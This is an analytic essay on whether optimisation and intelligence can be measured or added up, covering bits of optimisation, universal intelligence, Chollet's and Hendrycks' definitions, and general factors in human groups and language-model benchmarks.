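bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes. If someone achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least as good. That is one quarter of the outcomes, which makes 2 bits. If only one in a million outcomes were at least as good, the result would be about 20 bits.

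Bits add when the targets are independent. Suppose a safe has two dials, each with one correct position out of 1,024. Setting one dial correctly is worth 10 bits. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations has both dials right, so setting both is worth 20 bits. If one worker solves the first dial and another solves the second, each contributes 10 bits, for a total of exactly 20.

Bits can be added only when the targets are independent. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) applies the idea to hiring. Requiring above-average skill at mathematics eliminates half the candidates, which is one bit. Requiring the same in writing would add another bit if the two skills were unrelated. In practice they are correlated, so more than a quarter of candidates pass both tests and the total is less than 2 bits.

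We also have to judge each target separately. Suppose two workers each achieve the second best of eight outcomes, which is worth 2 bits each. We then rank the combined results by total score, giving 8 points for a best outcome, 7 for a second best, and so on. The workers' total is 14 points, and six of the 64 possible combinations score at least that much, including a best outcome paired with a third best. The joint result is therefore worth about 3.4 bits, less than the 4 bits we get by adding the workers' separate results.

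Addition fails badly when two searchers work on the same target. Suppose an engineer generates 1,000 random designs for a valve and keeps the best. On average, that design is in roughly the top one in 1,000, which is about 10 bits. A colleague who does the same also gets about 10 bits. The best of their 2,000 designs is in roughly the top one in 2,000, which is about 11 bits. In general, doubling a random search adds only about one bit, because log₂(2N) = log₂(N) + 1. Getting 20 bits would take about a million designs, or 1,000 engineers generating 1,000 each.

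Developers use the same kind of search when they have a language model write n answers and keep the one that a rating program scores highest. They often use the formula log(n) − (n − 1)/n to estimate how far this selection shifts the model's output. Doubling a large n also adds about one bit to this estimate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can greatly overstate the shift. In one example, the true shift never exceeds log 2, or one bit, however many answers the model writes. This happens if the model has only two equally likely answers, because the search cannot improve on the better one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula only as an upper bound.

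### What the bits leave out

The number of bits depends on how we rank the outcomes and on what we think would have happened without optimization. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, even for the same person with the same tastes. Bits also measure how rare a result is, not how valuable it is. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) notes that an AI system might find a solution that is vastly harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better.

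Attempts to fix this haven't worked so far. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) lists properties that a good measure should have, such as giving zero when the expected value of the outcome hasn't changed. It proves that any measure with all of these properties is a rescaled version of expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes. The essay suggests that a measure should add across independent events, as Shannon's measure of information does, but leaves this for future work.

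It is also unclear who should be credited with the bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Someone who buys a car gets an extremely improbable arrangement of atoms without designing any of it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. We could count its optimization once, for the programmers' work, or count it again for every game it plays. The total depends on this choice, so adding up bits across a thousand copies of a model may count the same achievement a thousand times.

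Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used, so that intelligence means *efficient* optimization. But such a ratio is an intensive quantity, like temperature. Suppose two workers each gain 20 bits in 10 hours, or 2 bits per hour. If they work on independent targets, they gain 40 bits in 20 hours of labour, which is still 2 bits per hour. If they run the same random search on the same target, they gain about 21 bits in those 20 hours, so their efficiency falls to about half of what either had alone.

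## Can general intelligence be defined as a single number?

A single number might show which of two systems is more intelligent even if we can't add their intelligence together, just as temperature shows which of two objects is hotter even though we can't add their temperatures together. To get such a number, we have to combine scores on many tasks, and the ranking may depend on how we weight them.

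Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on programming and 0.2 on planning, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.7.

| Weight of programming | Weight of planning | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

A leads with the first set of weights and B with the second. They tie when programming has a weight of about 0.56. We can't work out the right weights from the scores, so they have to come from somewhere else.

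### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid picking tasks by including every task a computer could set. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent chooses actions, and the *environment* responds to each one with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins them if it guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count of past results can do better if they are biased.

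The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (the letter is upsilon) |
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history |
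| E | All environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine* |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |

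An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, for example, the expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better in the environments with the most weight.

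The resulting rankings are plausible for simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one environment with a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, since most environments have some pattern it can exploit. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

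No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so universal intelligence is a definition rather than a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating random environments, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length.

### Changing the reference machine

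A program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Even a 20-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

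Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as the scale allows. They describe an environment in which only the first action matters. Suppose pressing the left button brings full reward forever, and pressing the right button brings none. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and all the original environments together a weight of 0.001. Every agent that starts with the left button then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001, however well it would do elsewhere. The machine needn't be elaborate, because making a program ten bits longer cuts its weight to about a thousandth.

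With similar constructions, they show that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on one machine, and that an AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score, which Hutter had helped to create, is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would let us exclude such strange ones, though Leike and Hutter agree that some of their machines are unnatural. We could require that the machine and some standard computer can simulate each other with short programs, but then we have to choose the standard computer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Universal intelligence therefore doesn't solve the weighting problem,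 because we still choose the weights indirectly when we choose a computer.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Some critics argue that universal intelligence is impossible because of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, these theorems show that every search method does equally well on average if we give equal weight to all possible problems.

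Suppose a program sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. If all eight sequences are equally likely, any rule, such as "repeat the last bit" or "always guess 0", is right for four of them.

Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorems don't apply, because universal intelligence doesn't weight environments equally. For example, if 000 and 111 are more common than the other six sequences, which are equally common, repeating the last bit works better than always guessing 0. The theorems therefore leave open whether one agent can be generally better than another, but they do show that we can't avoid choosing weights by treating all environments equally, because every agent would then tie.

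### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can make a system highly skilled at a task even if it can barely cope with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a stated range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge (*priors*), its experience, and how much the new situations differ from those it has already met.

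*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies Chollet's definition of intelligence to the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and built-in structure and reach the same level at a new board game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

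This definition also requires a choice of tasks, which Chollet makes explicit. He ties intelligence to a scope of application and thinks general AI should be compared with human intelligence. A system that specializes in a non-human range of tasks might do badly by his standard, but we would know that the choice of tasks was the reason.

A deployed model is a harder case because it can be capable without learning, like Drexler's expert who can't form new memories. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) therefore separates a deployed system's intelligence from its current learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic discussion of Chollet's ideas, similarly doubts that our ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Which measure is more useful depends on the job. A law firm that wants a model to check familiar contracts needs skill, but a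 laboratory that expects unfamiliar problems next year should also care how quickly the system learns.

### Capability and generality

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues use two quantities instead of one. They plot a system's average success at each level of difficulty, which gives its *agent characteristic curve*. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) explains that two systems can have the same average score but very different curves, for example if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones.

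*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) defines a system's generality by how much its results vary among tasks of the same difficulty. Generality is highest when the results don't vary at all. As an example, three systems take a test with equally many tasks at each of four difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
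| Level 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Level 3 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Level 4 (hardest) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose D always solves biology problems and never solves physics problems, and each subject makes up half the problems at every difficulty level. C is more general than D, even though they have the same average, because C's success depends only on difficulty. C is also more capable than E, though the two are equally general because neither's success varies within a level. A single number would not show both differences.

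This approach needs a scale of difficulty, but a task's difficulty may differ between people and machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator. If we measure difficulty by human performance, a machine may look less general than it would on a scale based on the computing required.

Other researchers grade generality in steps, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two of their schemes. Morris and colleagues combine levels of performance with just two levels of breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and propose five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

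### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more familiar standard, defining AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues started from 16 broad human abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones. Each of the remaining ten is worth up to 10 points.

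| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

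The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system with a score of 90% could still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile, and describe their equal weighting as one of many reasonable choices.

Other weights do change the score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor skills. A language model with no such skills could score at most 50% on that scale, however well it did on the mental tests.

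Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that strengths can hide a crippling weakness. A system with 90% on speed gets 9 points, even if it can't remember anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This comparison fits their scoring method poorly, because an average lets strong parts make up for weak ones.

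Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the ordinary average with the generalized mean

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. A lower p penalises weaknesses more. For example, scores of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%.

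Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%, one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues do. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is 0%. He proposes averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives a score of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati's criticism of the ordinary average is sound, but his replacement also depends on arbitrary choices. GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, so its geometric mean is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing any zero with one millionth. Using one hundredth instead would give about 39%, and using one billionth would give about 8%. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but percentages on two different scales can easily be close by chance.

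Human tests may also be unreliable when used on machines. In 2007, Legg and Hutter pointed out that such tests are designed on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a collection of special-purpose programs written to pass them. Someone could combine separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies into a system that got a respectable IQ score but was useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this risk by defining broad tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, and by recommending that testers rephrase questions or use new ones.

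### Can there be levels without a scale?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn about superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that a single number can't describe intelligence, but argue that higher levels of it can still exist. On the book's website, under the heading *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they argue that a single number can't describe animal intelligence either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

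The logic of this reply is sound. The weights affect how two systems rank only when each is better than the other at something. Suppose a third agent scores 0.95 on programming and 0.8 on planning. It beats both A and B whatever weights we choose, so we can rank it above them without agreeing on a scale.

But this works only if we limit the tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that if we include all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, we can construct an environment that treats them alike until their actions first differ and then rewards only one of them. To rank humans above chimpanzees, we have to leave out such artificial environments and consider only the problems they might actually face.

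The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that large gaps are possible, but we can't infer from it whether AI will be ahead of people in the same way. GPT-5 was strong at mathematics but had no lasting memory, so whether it ranked above or below a human depended on the task. Newer systems may have fewer weaknesses, but to rank one above humans without deciding how much each task counts, we would have to show that it does at least as well on every task that matters.

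### Where the system ends

Before we can score a system, we have to decide what is part of it and whether to count the computing it uses. The definitions differ on these points.

| Definition | What counts as the system | Whether computing cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Everything behind the interface | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Whatever does the learning | Experience and priors count, but computing doesn't |
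| Capability and generality (Hernández-Orallo) | Whatever the tester chooses to test | Only if difficulty reflects the computing a task requires |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks) | The model, without credit for external aids that hide a weakness | Speed is worth 10 points, but money and energy count for nothing |

Chollet's definition can give very different results depending on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose 1,000 cars in Drexler's self-driving fleet each drive for an hour, and their shared software learns to handle snow. Each car has acquired the skill with one hour of its own experience, but the fleet has used 1,000 hours, so the same event is efficient learning for the car and inefficient learning for the fleet. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's measure by dividing by a combined total of the data, energy, development and time required. To calculate that total, we have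 to decide how many hours are worth one unit of energy.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a tighter boundary. If a model looks up a fact with a search engine because it can't reliably recall it, they call this a "capability contortion", in which one strength compensates for a weakness. They say the same about putting long documents in the prompt to make up for a lack of long-term memory. Yet they would accept a memory module that continually adjusted the model's weights. This distinction makes sense if we want to know what the model itself can do, but a customer who only wants correct facts may not care whether they came from the weights or a search engine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related gap, since the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

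Universal intelligence draws the widest boundary around what counts as one agent. The agent π is only a rule that connects a history with the next action. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how it works inside, and say it could even be a person pressing buttons. If a company put 1,000 models behind one chat window, along with a program that chose the best of their answers, the whole pool would be one agent. A single model that gave the same responses with the same probabilities would earn the same reward in every environment, so it would have the same universal intelligence.

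The formula leaves out the resources an agent uses to produce each answer. It also leaves out delays. The agent and the environment take turns, so a pool that needs a year for each move scores as well as if it moved instantly. Legg and Hutter defend this. They consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence, since every real system already has limits, and a vastly more powerful kind of computer would not make its programs less intelligent. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

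That argument is good if intelligence is a property of a system, but weaker if it is a supply that someone pays for. Suppose the pool costs $1,000 per answer and the equivalent single model costs $1. They have the same universal intelligence, but $1,000 buys one answer from the pool or 1,000 from the single model. Legg and Hutter regard "intelligence per unit of computational resources" as an important goal for AI research, but they treat it as a separate quantity.

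## Do test scores show one general ability in people, groups and AI models?

Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide how much weight to give each ability in their definition of AGI. Psychologists have an older method that calculates the weights from test results. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. A *general factor* summarizes this tendency statistically, and psychologists call the one in people *g*. Researchers have since looked for general factors in small groups of people and in language models.

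Whether a strong general factor supports the resource view depends on what the factor measures. It can seem to support that view because it suggests a single ability that some systems have more of than others.

### How to extract a general factor

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move in perfect step, 0 if there is no such tendency, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues gave five tasks to 40 groups of three people and found these correlations between the groups' scores.

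| | Brainstorming | Visual puzzles | Moral judgments | Shopping plan | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.30 | | | | |
| Moral judgments | 0.12 | 0.27 | | | |
| Shopping plan | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | |
| **Weight in the general factor** | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

All ten correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a *positive manifold*. To get the weights in the last row, we first rescale the scores on each task so that their average is 0 and their variance, a measure of how much the groups differ, is 1. We then combine a group's rescaled scores z₁ to z₅ into one number:

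G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ + w₅z₅

We choose the weights that make G vary as much as possible from group to group, given that their squares must add up to 1. This G is the *first principal component*, the simplest version of a general factor. Its variance here is about 2.16, which is 43% of the five tasks' total variance of 5.

That percentage sounds more impressive than it is. If five tasks were completely unrelated, each component would still account for 20%. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

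(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The average correlation in the table is 0.28. At that average, the first factor would account for 42% of the variance with five tests but only 35% with ten, so using fewer tests makes a general factor look stronger. *Factor analysis*, a related method, is meant to count only the variance that the tests share. By that method, Woolley and colleagues' first factor accounts for 31%.

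### Is g a cause or a summary?

Spearman thought of g as "mental energy", which would make it like a fuel that every task draws on. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates this idea from the statistics. *Psychometric g* is the pattern in the scores, and few psychologists doubt that it exists. *Psychological g* is a single capacity that causes the pattern, and its existence is disputed because the pattern can arise without it.

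In Godfrey Thomson's 1916 *sampling theory*, each test draws on many small mental processes, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 100 processes, which vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 50. Two tests then share about 25 processes, and their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Real mental tests typically correlate about this strongly, but the example involves no general ability.

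*Mutualism* holds that separate abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier, so the two skills become correlated even if they started out unrelated. *Process overlap theory* is closer to Thomson's account. It holds that different tests require overlapping sets of processes, and that some processes, such as controlling attention, are needed for almost every test.

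Defenders of g have good evidence that it is stable and useful. According to Krakauer, g scores from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other, and g predicts educational attainment and job performance. But this evidence doesn't favour Spearman's explanation over Thomson's, because g could be stable and useful without causing the test scores. If two sets of tests are each long enough to draw on most of the 100 processes, they will rank people in nearly the same order.

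### Collective intelligence in groups of people

Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups also have a general factor, which they called *collective intelligence*, or *c*, in two studies with a total of 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours and finished by playing checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem. The first component of the groups' scores accounted for 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next component each time.

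A group's c score also predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. Surprisingly, c had little to do with the members' own intelligence. Across both studies, c had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average score on an intelligence test, which means that the average score accounts for only about 2% of the differences in c. The correlation with the highest score in the group was 0.19.

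Other traits of the groups predicted c better. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in the groups that wore recording badges). Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women in the sample were better at reading emotions.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the variance in group performance, which implies a correlation of about 0.9. They found no support for effects of turn-taking or the number of women. Chance alone can't explain the gap between this correlation and the 0.15 from Woolley and colleagues, because with their 192 groups the true correlation is unlikely to be above 0.3. Unreliable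 tests can weaken a correlation, but the tests or the participants probably also differed in some important way.

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples from four studies, with 487 groups in total. They concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, but the disagreement continued.

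Two reviews came to different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the original tests. Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone were on the team. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part.

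Rowe and colleagues also compared how well c and IQ predict what a group does on later tasks.

| Predictor | Correlation with group performance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.26 | 8 samples, 857 groups |
| Members' average IQ, in studies of c | 0.06 | 5 samples, 366 groups |
| Members' average IQ, in earlier research on groups | 0.28 | 3 earlier meta-analyses |

The first two rows favour c, but the third suggests that IQ predicts group performance about as well. Rowe and colleagues judged that around 80% of the studies were too small to detect the correlations reliably, and advised organisations not to adopt c yet.

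The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. *High-performing teams* (2024) describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity needed several factors. Barlow studied groups working online and likewise concluded, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, that performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on the members' intelligence. So groups that are good at one puzzle probably tend to be good at others, but the evidence that c is separate from the members' abilities is much weaker.

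### A stronger factor in language models

Language models are convenient subjects for this research because they don't get tired and many have public scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing near-duplicates, they compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge.

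All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general factor, one for each kind of test, but they found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

They give two reasons why the factor might be stronger in models. First, some of the tests had thousands of questions, far more than a person could answer before becoming exhausted, so luck had little effect on the scores. The average correlation fell to 0.63 when they used only the six shortest tests. Second, the tests were less varied than a good set of human tests, with no spatial puzzles and no measures of memory or speed. Nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic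 subjects. Its three sets of knowledge questions had correlations of 0.98 or more with each other, so including all three was almost the same as counting one test three times.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current testing, since benchmarks with different names may largely measure the same thing. The strength of the factor depends on which models and tests researchers choose. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on a different set of tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between those tests as 0.56.

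### Did the factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor changes as AI develops. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

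He then left out GPQA Diamond, which is newer than many of the models, and divided the rest by release date.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger networks and trained them on more data, which improved every skill at once. They later began to specialise. For example, some trained models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which helps more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts.

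The last row is weak evidence. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a statistical test. With four models and four benchmarks, even random scores would give a first component of roughly 60% on average, so 64% is almost no evidence either way. When he added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated, the first component stayed above 90%. But the large differences between old and new models in that method can hide a change among the newest.

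The better evidence for a decline comes from the two middle periods. With GPQA Diamond included, the first component fell from 92% to 77%, based on seven models in each period, though it was clearly stronger than chance in both. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which could weaken the correlations even if models had not specialised. When most models get nearly everything right on a test, which researchers call *saturation*, the small remaining differences are more likely to be due to luck or faulty questions. Krakauer discusses this problem but attributes the fall to real differences between models.

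He also argues that models trade one skill for another. After he subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this results from the subtraction itself. Since the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, subtracting the factor is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

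After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had a correlation of 0.53. This suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate skills in these models, although 19 models are a small sample.

### Why models might improve at everything together

Scores on two tests can be correlated even if they don't depend on one ability. For example, vocabulary and running speed are correlated among children aged 6 to 12 because older children know more words and run faster. Release dates could similarly make language models' test scores correlated, since developers build each new model to beat the previous one on every test.

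Krakauer checked this by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and using only each model's distance above or below it. For the children, this would mean comparing each child with others of the same age. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After its effect was removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but every correlation was still positive. Release date therefore explains only part of the general factor, unless progress came in sudden jumps that a straight line can't remove.

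A second possible cause is shared training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which cover law, medicine and programming together. A developer who collects more and better text will improve a model in all three. Thomson's account may then describe language models better than Spearman's, with the facts and patterns in the text replacing the mental processes Thomson described. Many of the models that Ilić and Gignac studied were also adapted versions of other developers' models. They removed duplicates by comparing names, which can't identify every pair of related models.

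Developers also know which benchmarks matter for publicity and can train their models for them. If one company trains its model for all five benchmarks and another trains for none, the scores will be correlated even if the two models are equally good at everything else. If each company trains for a different benchmark, the correlations will fall, and the models will look more specialised than they are. Missing scores add to the uncertainty. Only 42% of the cells in Krakauer's table of models and benchmarks contain a score, and most of the scores come from the developers' own reports.

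Ilić and Gignac also found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of weights, with scores rising fastest below about 10 billion weights. Larger models usually take more computing to train, so the factor may partly reflect how much computing developers used. Correlations among models that companies have already released can't separate the effects of size and data. Researchers can test these effects more directly in models than in people, by training several models that differ only in size or data and seeing which scores change.

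Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or achievement, which is how much a model has already learned. Their distinction is close to Chollet's between efficient learning and skill.

### Putting every model on one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI assumes a single dimension of ability in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

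expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch model's curve with an added slope that describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so the method can compare models that never took the same test. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects them. Other models' results help determine how much the tests differ in difficulty. Such comparisons are useful because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers stop reporting them.

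Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so the scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the sum of two models' scores has no meaning.

Like an average, the index doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. If a programming test and a planning test have the same difficulty and slope, a model that scores 60% on both gets the same best-fitting capability as a model that scores 90% on one and 30% on the other.

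Weaknesses that all models share are even easier to miss. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. If every model scores zero on a memory test, its scores can't correlate with those on other tests, so it drops out of the calculation. The first component could then account for 90% of the variance in the remaining tests even though every model lacked an ability that most people have.

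### Why a general factor doesn't show that ability can be pooled

Researchers calculate a general factor from the total scores of people or models that worked separately. Suppose two models each solve 50 of the 100 questions on a mathematics test, and a perfect verifier picks out the correct answer whenever either model finds it. The pair can solve only 50 questions if both models solve the same ones, but all 100 if they solve different halves of the test. The table of scores records only that each model got 50%, so any general factor calculated from it is the same in both cases, even though pooling helps in only one.

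The collective factor, c, comes from the scores of people who actually worked together, but it also doesn't show whether working together helped. Taking 20 points off every group's score on every task would change none of the correlations, so c would look just as strong. There could be a collective factor even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone. *Collective intelligence in teams* accordingly describes research on c and research on *synergy*, the gain from working together, as separate streams.

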